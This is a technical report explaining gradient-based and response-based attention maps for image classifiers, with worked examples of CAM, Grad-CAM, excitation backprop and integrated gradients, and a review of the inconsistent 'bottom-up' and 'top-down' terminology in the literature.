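# Gradient-based and response-based attention maps: "bottom-up" and "top-down" visual explanations of deep networks

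## How an image classifier reaches its output and what a heatmap of it shows

An attention map is a heatmap that scores each region of an image by its importance to a neural network's output. Given a photograph of a cat on a sofa, an image classifier returns a label and a confidence score. The attention map adds a colored overlay to the photograph, usually red over the regions that counted most and blue over those that counted least. People who build classifiers for medicine, industrial inspection or driving use these maps to check whether a correct label is based on relevant evidence or on an incidental feature of the background.

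Attention maps fall into two main families. A gradient-based map needs a backward pass, which is a calculation that runs from the network's output towards its input. A response-based map uses only the values that the network produces on the way forward. Researchers also call the families "bottom-up" and "top-down", but they disagree about which is which. Understanding either kind of map requires knowing how a network gets from pixels to a label.

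### From pixels to a class score

Most of the methods grew up around convolutional neural networks. An image enters such a network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters, each a block of weights that might cover 3×3 positions. The layer slides every filter across its input, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the result as

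f(i, j, k) = max(w_k · x(i, j), 0)

where x(i, j) is the patch of input centered on position (i, j) and w_k holds the weights of filter k. (Most networks also add a constant, the bias, before taking the maximum.) The maximum with zero is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

Without a nonlinear step such as the ReLU between them, stacked linear layers are equivalent to a single linear layer. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, passed the same data through two layers without a ReLU and through one layer holding their combined weights, and the outputs agreed to within rounding error. The ReLU prevents this equivalence because its slope changes at zero.

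Each value f(i, j, k) is a response, which many papers call an activation. The responses of one filter at all positions form a grid called a feature map. Each filter has its own channel, numbered by k, so a layer with 512 filters has 512 channels and 512 feature maps. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the grid is called a feature map because a high value typically indicates that the feature the filter has learned to recognize is present at that position. Filters in later layers span all the channels of the previous layer and cover larger regions of the original image. The grids usually get smaller in later layers, so the last convolutional layer tends to have few positions, though it has many channels.

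The network then turns this stack of grids into one number per class. Older designs unrolled the grids into a long list and fed it to fully connected layers, in which every output has its own weight for every input. Lin and colleagues objected that fully connected layers overfit and act as a black box between the feature maps and the classes. They proposed global average pooling (GAP) instead, which replaces each feature map with its mean and has no weights to learn. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, their network had a test error of 10.41% with GAP and 11.59% with a fully connected layer. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered the fully connected version's error to 10.88%. The difference is modest, but the design caught on. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes modern convolutional networks as reducing or dropping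 fully connected layers in favor of operations like GAP.

Lin and colleagues needed one feature map per class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used a looser arrangement that matters a good deal for attention maps. Their networks can have any number of feature maps before GAP, and a single fully connected layer after it holds one weight for each pair of class and channel. The class score, also called the logit, is the weighted sum of the means:

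S_c = Σ_k w_k^c F_k

Here F_k is the pooled value of channel k and w_k^c is its weight for class c. (Zhou and colleagues call F_k an average in their text and write it as a sum in their formula. The two differ only by a constant factor, the number of positions. The example below uses the mean.)

### A toy network

Take a network whose last convolutional layer has two channels with 2×2 feature maps, followed by GAP and linear weights for two classes, cat and dog. For one particular image the values are these:

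| Channel | Feature map | Mean after GAP | Weight for cat | Weight for dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A1 = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | A2 = [[0, 0], [0, 2]] | 0.5 | −1 | 3 |

Channel 1 responds only in the top left of the image and channel 2 only in the bottom right. The class scores are

cat: 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1.5

dog: (−1) × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5

so the network's label is "cat". A last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, which gives about 0.73 for cat and 0.27 for dog. The softmax ties the classes together: the probability of cat can rise merely because the score for dog has fallen. Many map methods start from the class score for this reason.

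GAP discards position. Both scores would be the same whichever of the four cells of A1 held the 4. The output doesn't show where in the image the evidence was, so we have to go back to the grids, or further back to the pixels, to find it.

### Forward pass, backward pass, gradient

The forward pass calculates scores from pixels. The backward pass works from the scores back toward the pixels and calculates gradients. A gradient is the change in a score per small change in a value that feeds into it. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 3x − 1). At x = 2 it gives 5, and at x = 2.01 it gives 5.03, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. At x = 0 the unit gives 0, and a small change to x leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is 0. Increasing x to 1 would raise the output to 2, but the gradient at x = 0 doesn't reflect this because it describes only the effect of small changes around the current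 value.

The backward pass computes every gradient in a network in one sweep by applying the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output and multiplying the local rates of change layer by layer. The gradients could also be found by nudging values one at a time, but each nudge requires a forward pass, and a color image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 input values. The two methods agree, up to numerical error. Birchfield derived the gradients of a small classifier by hand and compared them with the results of tiny nudges. The largest discrepancy was about one part in a billion.

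During training, the backward pass computes the gradient of an error measure with respect to the weights, and the training procedure uses it to adjust the weights. For an attention map, the weights stay fixed, and the backward pass computes the gradient of one class score with respect to the pixels or the responses.

### From a coarse grid to a heatmap

Many methods in both families produce a grid the size of the last feature maps. For a 224×224-pixel input, *Upsample Anything* (2025) lists grids of 7×7 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, 14×14 for the image-and-text model CLIP, and 16×16 for DINOv2 and DINOv3, which are trained on unlabeled images. A 7×7 grid has 49 values for 50,176 pixels, so each value covers a 32×32-pixel square.

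Upsampling fills in values for the remaining pixels. A common method, which *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) also uses, is bilinear interpolation. It gives every pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid values, with more weight on the closer ones. The result looks like a soft blob, but its smooth outline comes from the interpolation, and the network provided no more detail than the original 49 values.

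Normalization then fits the values to a color scale. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two versions. One sets negative values to zero and divides the rest by the maximum. The other, min-max scaling, subtracts the minimum and divides by the range, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. Both still show which region of a single image is strongest, but they discard a good deal of information.

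Scaling each heatmap to its own range hides the magnitude of its values. A map whose values run from 0 to 10 can look identical to one whose values run from 0 to 0.01, and a map with almost no activation still has a red spot somewhere. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*. In their heatmaps for classifiers of diseased barley grains, the peak of every map got the same shade although the underlying values could differ drastically. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which draws heatmaps for concepts, measures a related problem in a test with synthetic tags. On images that did not contain the concept, the measured activation was 0.4406 when each map had its own scale and 0.0001 when the scale came from a set of reference examples.

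Scaling a map for display can also hide the sign of its values. Min-max scaling paints a map with values from −5 to −1 in the full range of colors, with red at −1, although every region counts against the class. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of map methods, takes absolute values before scaling, which makes strong evidence against a class look the same as strong evidence for it. This is defensible in a benchmark that compares methods with different output scales, but it would mislead someone trying to understand one prediction. A single extreme value can also squeeze all the others into nearly the same shade. Min-max scaling fails on a constant map because it divides by the range of values, which is zero. *endoExplain* (2026), an audit of classifiers for colonoscopy images, counted one such map among 6,000.

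To preserve the magnitudes, Tětková and colleagues use one scale for a whole set of images. They base it on the 99th percentile of the values so that a few outliers don't distort it. This works only within one method, because different methods produce values on different scales.

### Three things called attention

The word "attention" has three meanings in this literature, and only the first is the subject here. An attention map in the sense above is a picture someone makes of a network's output. The network does not need a component called attention, and the toy network has none.

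In its second sense, attention is a trained module in the network that reweights features during the forward pass. A well-known example is the squeeze-and-excitation block, which computes a weight for each channel from the current image and multiplies the channel's feature map by it. Birchfield lists SENet, the network built around this block, as the winner of the 2017 ImageNet competition, with a top-5 error of 2.25%. Removing such a module changes the network's scores, unlike removing a heatmap.

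The third sense is self-attention, the operation in transformers by which each image patch takes in information from the other patches, in proportions that the network computes for each image. Those proportions are numbers attached to image regions, so one can draw them as a heatmap, which makes the third sense hard to distinguish from the first. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of papers that apply a popular gradient-based method to transformers, lists the unclear boundary between the two kinds of heatmap as a recurring problem.

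### Where the object is, and what the output depended on

People may want an attention map, also called a saliency map, to show where the object is or which parts of the image the output depended on. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) states that the field has no consensus on what the maps are for. For a good classifier and an ordinary photograph, the two answers are largely the same, so the difference is easy to miss. They differ when a classifier recognizes an animal by its background.

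*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier of this kind, which the researchers deliberately trained badly. It learned to tell wolves from huskies from 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow or background as a possible cue. After they saw which image regions drove the predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. A picture that outlined the animal would probably not have pointed them to the snow. The group was small, however, and answering the same questions twice may itself have led some students to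 change their answers.

The wolf and snow example used 20 images, but larger networks also rely on backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested this with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. They trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, only on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. On test images with all four combinations of bird and background, it got 68.4% right overall and 33.4% in its worst combination, below the 50% expected from guessing. When 240 of the 4,795 training images showed birds on the opposite background, the figures rose to 93.6% and 74.9%. Newer models can have the same weakness. Qwen3-VL, a recent vision-language model, scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% in its worst combination, with no training on the task and a prompt telling it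 to ignore the background.

A classifier can label a landbird in front of a lake a waterbird. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) shows such a case and attributes the error to the water. A heatmap meant to explain this output should therefore highlight the lake. If it highlights the bird instead, it is wrong as an explanation, even though it would be right for a map meant to locate the object.

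Researchers measure localization and faithfulness separately, at least in principle. A localization score compares the map with a box or mask that a person drew around the object. Faithfulness is how well the map tracks what the output depends on, and researchers usually test it by changing parts of the image and recording the effect on the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a map can match the human mask perfectly and still be unfaithful if the network relied on something outside the mask. Conversely, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) notes that a faithful map can reveal that the network relies on an unintended shortcut.

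Birchfield built an example in which the feature the classifier relies on is known in advance. He trained a classifier on images of cats and automobiles after adding a white 5×5-pixel square to the top left corner of every automobile image. The classifier scored 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on images without it, so it depended on the corner. On the marked images, heatmaps from two gradient-based methods peaked inside the square 96% and 100% of the time. Both methods located the feature the classifier used, but a localization score based on a box around the car would count nearly all of those peaks as misses unless the box reached into the corner.

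Real data has no planted marker, and localization and faithfulness can diverge without anyone noticing. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a classifier of brain tumors on MRI scans with an extra objective that rewards consistent heatmaps when the image is flipped or cropped. The peak of the map fell inside the tumor in 36.02% of cases, up from 27.24% under ordinary training. Of three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. They used one dataset and one random seed, so the exact figures deserve little weight. For pituitary tumors, both versions of the classifier were right more than 94% of the time, but the peak of the map fell inside the tumor in fewer than 13% of cases. Either the maps were poor or the classifier was using something other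 than the tumor, and we can't determine which from a localization score. The second explanation is plausible because earlier work had shown that the tumor type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumor.

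## What "bottom-up" and "top-down" mean, and why papers use them in opposite ways

Diagrams of a neural network often place the pixels at the bottom and the class scores at the top, so "bottom-up" suggests a calculation that starts from the image and "top-down" suggests one that starts from the class. Researchers have used both words for attention maps since at least 2016. CAM (class activation mapping) adds up the last feature maps, weighted by the final layer's weights for the class. Grad-CAM adds up feature maps using weights derived from gradients of the class score. Each method is called "bottom-up" in some papers and "top-down" in others.

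### The loan from human attention

The terms come from research on human vision. A flash at the edge of view draws the eye whatever a person is doing, which is an example of bottom-up attention. Someone searching for lost keys looks for small metallic things, which is top-down attention because knowledge and goals steer it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They started from Selective Tuning, a biologically inspired model of attention. In that model, the stimulus passes up through a pyramid of neurons, and a second process then runs back down from a chosen output, selecting the most relevant neurons at each level. Each neuron is either selected or not, so the resulting map has only two values. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each neuron a probability of being selected, which produces a graded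 map.

Their method, excitation backprop, puts all the probability on the class of interest and hands it down layer by layer. A unit i passes its probability to the units below it by the rule

P(j | i) = a_j w_ji / Σ_k a_k w_ki

where a_j is the response of unit j and w_ji is the weight of its connection to unit i. Only connections with non-negative weights take part, and the others receive nothing. A unit's total is the sum of what all the units above it pass down:

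P(j) = Σ_i P(j | i) P(i)

Suppose a class unit takes input from three units with responses 4, 1 and 5 and weights 0.5, 3 and −3. The two positive products are 2 and 3, so those units receive probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The third unit has the largest response but receives nothing because its weight is negative. One layer further down, a unit that supplies 25% of the first unit's positive input and 50% of the second's receives 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. The calculation can stop at any convolutional layer, and summing the probabilities across channels at each position gives the map.

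The ordinary gradient of the class score at those three units would be 0.5, 3 and −3, which are the weights. Excitation backprop also takes the responses into account, drops the negative weights and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It needs non-negative responses, which the ReLU guarantees. It runs backward through the network and treats ReLU and max-pooling layers exactly as ordinary backpropagation does, but it carries shares of probability rather than rates of change.

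The maps differ by class. For one photograph of a family, the map for "couple" covered the two adults, while the map for "father" mostly covered the child. But in a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the basic map for "elephant" did not suppress the zebra, so Zhang and colleagues added a contrastive version. It subtracts the probabilities of a hypothetical "non-elephant" unit, whose weights have the opposite signs, from those of the elephant unit. With the numbers above, the reversed unit would send all its probability to the third unit, so the values passed down would be 0.4, 0.6 and −1. At the end, the method sets the negative values in the map to zero.

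Excitation backprop is "top-down" in two senses, because its signal starts from a goal, the chosen class, and travels down through the network. CAM is top-down only in the first sense, since it uses the weights of a chosen class but sends nothing back through the network. Whether CAM counts as top-down therefore depends on which sense a paper uses, and much of the later disagreement comes from this ambiguity.

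### The same words the other way round

The first version of *Attention Branch Network* (Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues, December 2018) introduced a classifier with a built-in attention map and sorted existing methods into two groups. Gradient-based methods were bottom-up, and methods that use the responses of a forward pass were top-down. The bottom-up group included Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over many noisy copies of an image. CAM was the main example of a top-down method.

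Fukui and colleagues used "bottom-up" for a method that sends a signal from the class score down towards the pixels, the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' usage. They gave no reason for the choice. Their conclusion already called the kind of method they had extended "response-based", and the 2019 version of the paper replaced "bottom-up" and "top-down" with "gradient-based" and "response-based".

Later papers from the same group at Chubu University reused the labels with a new meaning. *Attention Mining Branch for Optimizing Attention Map* (Iwayoshi, Mitsuhara et al., 2021) calls a map bottom-up if it comes from the local responses of convolutions and top-down if it comes from class information in the output. This moved Grad-CAM from the bottom-up group to the top-down group, which already included CAM. *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch*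 (Maruyama, Fukui et al., 2022) makes the same distinction.

Both papers still classed SmoothGrad as bottom-up, though it doesn't fit this definition. When used to explain a classification, SmoothGrad averages gradients of a class score, so it depends on class information as much as Grad-CAM does. Their other example, VisualBackProp, fits better because it works from averages of the feature maps in each layer. Maruyama and colleagues also wrote that bottom-up methods require backpropagation. Backpropagation defined the group in 2018, but a definition based on local responses doesn't require it. The definition seems to have changed while the group kept some of its old members and the properties attributed to them.

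Meanwhile, a group in Montreal used the terms in the opposite way to the 2018 usage. In *Deep weakly-supervised learning methods for classification and localization in histology images*, Rony, Belharbi and colleagues (2019) surveyed networks that learn from image labels alone and then locate tumors in tissue samples. They called a method bottom-up if it uses information from the forward pass. Some of these methods, such as CAM, build a map of local scores and pool it into a class score, while others propose boxes in the image and score each box. They called a method top-down if it uses information from a backward pass, an approach they described as inspired by human visual attention. Their examples were excitation backprop, Grad-CAM and a network by Cao and colleagues with added feedback layers, whose units adjust repeatedly to raise the score of a chosen class. Fukui and colleagues had instead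 classed CAM as top-down and Grad-CAM as bottom-up.

According to the survey, bottom-up methods are easier to implement and more popular. Top-down methods can query the network about any label and produce maps at every layer, but they require more computation. These are generalizations about the two families, and one case in the survey's own experiments fits them poorly. Rony and colleagues note that Grad-CAM and CAM are equivalent when the network's last layer is linear, as it was in all the ResNets they tested. A top-down method and a bottom-up method then give the same map, so the labels can't describe a property of the map itself in that case.

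The lab has since had trouble applying its own scheme. *Guided Interpretable Facial Expression Recognition via Spatial Action Unit Cues* (Belharbi, Pedersoli and colleagues, 2024) repeats the survey's two labels but places Ablation-CAM among the methods that use backward information. Ablation-CAM uses only forward passes, switching off one channel at a time and measuring how far the class score falls. The paper also puts a variant of Score-CAM in that group, though Score-CAM too works by running altered images forward. *Leveraging Transformers for Weakly Supervised Object Localization in Unconstrained Videos* (Murtaza, Pedersoli and colleagues, 2024) avoids the labels and distinguishes methods that use only a forward pass from those that use both passes, but it makes the same placement.

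In *PixelCAM* (Guichemerre, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025), an appendix table with "Bottom-up" in its heading includes Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, two relatives of Grad-CAM that need gradients. Taken at face value, the heading is the opposite of what the lab's survey says, but it may be left over from an earlier draft.

### Three questions behind two words

The labels conflate three separate questions: whether the computation needs a backward pass, whether the map is class-specific (meaning it changes with the class one asks about), and whether someone must change or retrain the network before the map is available. Rony and colleagues sort methods by whether they need a backward pass, while Iwayoshi and colleagues sort them by whether the map is class-specific. In 2018, Fukui and colleagues also sorted by the backward pass, and treated the need for retraining as going along with that distinction.

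| Method | Needs a backward pass? | Class-specific? | Must the network change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | Yes | No |
| Excitation backprop | Yes, but not ordinary gradients | Yes, more sharply in the contrastive version | No |
| Feedback network (Cao and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CAM | No | Yes | Only if it doesn't already end in GAP and one fully connected layer |
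| Attention Branch Network | No | No, one map per image | Yes |
| Score-CAM | No | Yes | No |
| Ablation-CAM | No | Yes | No, apart from switching channels off temporarily |
| Eigen-CAM | No | No | No |

Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, and the table contains six of them (CAM accounts for two, depending on the network). The two missing combinations both pair a backward pass with a map that is not class-specific. Methods with this pairing do exist. *Neuron Abandoning Attention Flow* (2024) groups methods only by whether their maps are class-specific, and gradient-based methods appear in both groups.

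Several of the methods are hard to place in any two-category scheme. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight responses, so it falls into both categories if methods are sorted by the quantities they use. Sorting them by whether they need a backward pass puts it in only one. CAM needs no gradient, yet *Beyond Softmax* (2025) lists it under gradient-based methods, apparently because Grad-CAM and its successors generalize it.

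Score-CAM is harder to place in the 2018 scheme. It weights each feature map by running perturbed copies of the image through the network, as *Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* (2022) describes. It therefore uses only forward computation, like Fukui and colleagues' top-down group, but leaves the network unmodified, like their bottom-up group. Eigen-CAM also runs forward on an unmodified network, but it takes the first principal component of the feature maps, roughly the single pattern that best summarizes them. This calculation doesn't use a class, so Eigen-CAM produces the same map for "cat" as for "dog" on a given image.

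The Attention Branch Network also produces a single map for an ordinary classification, because it merges its class maps into one. A multi-task version produces one map per task. Class labels guide the network's training, so the map is derived from class information, which is presumably why Iwayoshi and colleagues count it as top-down. But the map is not class-specific, because a user cannot choose which class it explains.

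A method can also fall between changing a network and leaving it as it was. Maruyama and colleagues took a trained network that chooses a robot's movements, froze its weights and attached a new branch, which they trained to predict the movement that the original network would choose. This left the robot's behavior unchanged, but the map comes from a branch that learned to imitate the network's decisions rather than from the part that made them.

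Other papers use clearer names for the split. *Re-Attention Transformer for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) distinguishes activation-based from gradient-based approaches, and *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023) distinguishes gradient-based from gradient-free ones. This report calls a map "gradient-based" if computing it requires a backward pass and "response-based" if it does not. A gradient-based map may also use responses, and a response-based map may take one forward pass or thousands.

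On these definitions, Grad-CAM is gradient-based, while CAM, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM, Eigen-CAM and the Attention Branch Network are response-based. Excitation backprop computes no derivative, but it loosely counts as gradient-based because it uses a backward pass, which is what matters for most of the practical comparisons. Neither term indicates whether a method is class-specific or requires retraining.

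### The 2018 argument, premise by premise

Fukui and colleagues had a practical reason for dividing the field as they did. They wanted a map that the network could use while it was still classifying the image, and they argued for building it on CAM. In the terms just fixed, the comparison behind their choice has four premises:

1. Gradient-based methods need backpropagation.
2. Gradient-based methods work without retraining or changing the network.
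3. Response-based methods need only forward computation.
4. Response-based methods need a changed and retrained network.

If all four hold, anyone who wants an attention map must accept either a backward pass or a retrained network.

The two premises about the direction of computation are true by definition, so no later method could have overturned them. For example, a map computed without a backward pass would not be gradient-based. The premises don't establish how much computation a backward pass takes, which has to be measured.

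Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad leave the network unchanged. They can do so because training already relies on gradients, so any network trained in the usual way can supply them afterward. But the definition of a gradient-based method doesn't require the network to stay unchanged. Cao and colleagues' feedback network, which Zhang and colleagues discussed in 2016, computes its map with a backward process and needs extra layers to do so. Other methods use gradient-based maps to retrain the network. Iwayoshi and colleagues describe one, GAIN, which hides the region that Grad-CAM marks, runs the masked image through the network and updates the weights. This retraining is meant to improve the map, though Grad-CAM can produce one without it.

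The premise that response-based methods need retraining is the weakest of the four, because whether CAM needs it depends on the original network. It does for a network like VGG, an older design that ends in several fully connected layers. Those layers have to be replaced with GAP and the network trained again, which may reduce accuracy. When Fukui and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate of a VGG network rose from 26.24% to 27.42%. The error rate of ResNet-152 barely changed, going from 22.19% to 22.11%. They explained that a ResNet already ends in GAP and a fully connected layer, so it has nearly the structure that CAM requires.

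CAM wasn't the only response-based method available, either. RISE, also from 2018, covers random parts of the image and records how the class score changes, without gradients or retraining. *Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* groups it with Score-CAM for this reason. So the generalization was already false when Fukui and colleagues made it, although it was true of the method they cared about. With such methods, a user can avoid both a backward pass and retraining, but may instead need many forward passes or, with Eigen-CAM, have to accept a map that doesn't depend on the class.

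Their reason for choosing a response-based map is easier to defend than the comparison. They held that gradient-based maps are incompatible with a trained attention module inside the network. "Incompatible" seems too strong, since GAIN uses a Grad-CAM map to shape what a network learns. But GAIN needs a backward pass to compute the map, then a second forward pass on the masked image. The gradient of a class score can't be computed before the score, so the map comes too late to influence the pass that produced that score. A response-based map from an earlier layer or a side branch can be ready in time.

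## Pixel-level gradient maps: sensitivity of the class score to each pixel

The simplest gradient-based map needs only a finished network and one backward pass. It gives a value for every pixel, compared with the 49 values of a 7×7 feature-map grid. (The backward pass can also stop earlier, at the feature maps, which is where Grad-CAM takes its gradients.)

### The plain gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a classifier in which the importance of each pixel is obvious. Suppose the class score is linear in the image:

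S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

Here I is the image written out as one long list of pixel values, and w_c holds one weight per value. The size of each weight then shows how much its pixel matters to class c. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

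The backward pass computes w, which corresponds to the weights in the linear classifier. A color image has three gradients per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three. A pixel with gradients of −0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 gets 0.8 on the map.

Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects, with a network trained only on image labels. They took the top 5% of pixels on the map as examples of the object's colors and the bottom 30% as examples of the background's, and a color segmentation algorithm used these examples to separate the two. In the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, this method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object locations. The result is respectable, but it is partly due to the segmentation step, which they added because the gradient map may mark only the most distinctive part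 of an object.

A large value on the map means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot, but the pixel may still contribute little to the score. Take a linear score S = 3a + 0.5b for two pixels with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. The gradients are 3 and 0.5, but pixel a contributes 0.3 to the score and pixel b contributes 0.45. A variant called "gradient × input" computes these contributions by multiplying each gradient by its pixel value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the products add up to the output only when the model is linear. The method also can't highlight pixels whose value is 0. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is stored as 0, the product is 0 everywhere on the ball, even if the network recognized the ball correctly.

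A large value does not mean that the pixel counts in favor of the class, because taking absolute values removes the gradient's sign. The sign is hard to interpret anyway. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a white ball on a dark background would have a positive gradient for "ball" and a dark ball on a bright background a negative one, although both are equally good evidence of a ball. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. For handwritten digits, which are always white, the positive gradients are informative by themselves.

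### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two early methods keep the backward pass but change how it handles each ReLU. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced deconvolution as a way to show which pattern in an image had activated a unit deep inside a network. The method sets every other response in that unit's layer to zero, then works back to the pixels by repeatedly undoing the pooling, applying a ReLU and filtering. Simonyan and colleagues then showed that this differs from the ordinary backward pass only at the ReLU.

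Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two treatments of the ReLU in *Striving for Simplicity* and called the result guided backpropagation. Let x be a ReLU's input in the forward pass, and R the gradient reaching it from the layer above in the backward pass.

- Backpropagation passes R on if x is positive, and otherwise passes on 0.
- Deconvolution passes R on if R is positive, whatever x was.
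- Guided backpropagation passes R on only if both are positive.

Two units are enough to separate the three rules:

| Unit | Value on the way forward (x) | Incoming gradient (R) | Backpropagation | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1 (off) | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| B | 2 (on) | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

Unit A was off, so its true gradient is 0, but deconvolution still passes on the +3. Unit B was on and counts against the class: raising its input by 0.01 would lower the score by 0.04. Only ordinary backpropagation passes on this negative gradient. If unit A had been on, all three rules would have passed on its +3.

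Springenberg and colleagues blocked negative gradients because these come from units that reduce the output being visualized. They also had a practical reason, since their network had no max-pooling layers. Deconvolution relies on a record of where each pooling maximum was, and without it the method produced no recognizable structure for the higher layers, whereas guided backpropagation gave sharp images.

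The result of guided backpropagation is no longer a derivative of anything, and Springenberg and colleagues themselves call it an "imputed" version of the gradient. For example, ReLU(x) and 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) are the same function, with a gradient of 1 at x = 1. Guided backpropagation returns 1 for the first expression and 2 for the second, because it drops the −1 from the subtracted term. The map therefore depends on how the network is constructed as well as on the function it computes. The map also looks much the same after random numbers replace the trained weights, which is a more serious problem for its faithfulness.

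The sharpness of guided backpropagation's maps is therefore weak evidence in its favor. When Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 random images, the method gave the sharpest maps for some but tended to fail on others, especially those with a uniform background. In images with two objects, it seemed the worst of the methods at distinguishing the two classes.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

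A pixel can matter a great deal to a score and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the smallest possible example, a network with one input and one ReLU:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 0 at x = 0, rises in step with x until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so y = 1. The input has raised the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0 because the function is flat there, an effect called saturation. Gradient × input also gives 0, since 2 × 0 = 0. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation return 0 too, because both discard negative gradients and the gradient that reaches the ReLU from the output is −1.

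Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids the problem by adding up gradients along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the input x. The baseline stands for the absence of a signal, and for images it is usually a black picture. The value for pixel i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This is exactly the rise in the output. The match is no accident: the values for all pixels always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

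In practice, a computer approximates the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points, each of which requires one forward and one backward pass. In the example, five points give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96. A single point, placed at the input, gives 0, and with a baseline of zero this single-point version equals gradient × input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total. They advise users to check the sum and add points if it is too far from that total.

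Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Take the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole rise of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight path. Another method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective". They argued for the straight path as the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four new sets of conditions, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class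 of attribution methods. These results justify choosing integrated gradients only if the user wants a method that meets those conditions.

The choice of baseline also visibly affects the map. With a black baseline, the factor x_i − x′_i is 0 for every black pixel, so the black ball disappears from this map too. A low score isn't enough to make a baseline suitable. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change can have a score of zero for "elephant", and using it as the baseline would add artifacts of that photograph to the map.

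### Why the maps look noisy

Plain gradient maps of photographs tend to look like static, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. One possible cause is that a pixel's gradient changes sharply with tiny changes to the image. Smilkov and colleagues took an image that a trained network classified correctly, added noise too faint for a person to see, and tracked the gradient of a single pixel along the line between the two versions. Although the network classified every image on the line correctly, the pixel's gradient varied by amounts that were large even relative to the strongest gradient in the image.

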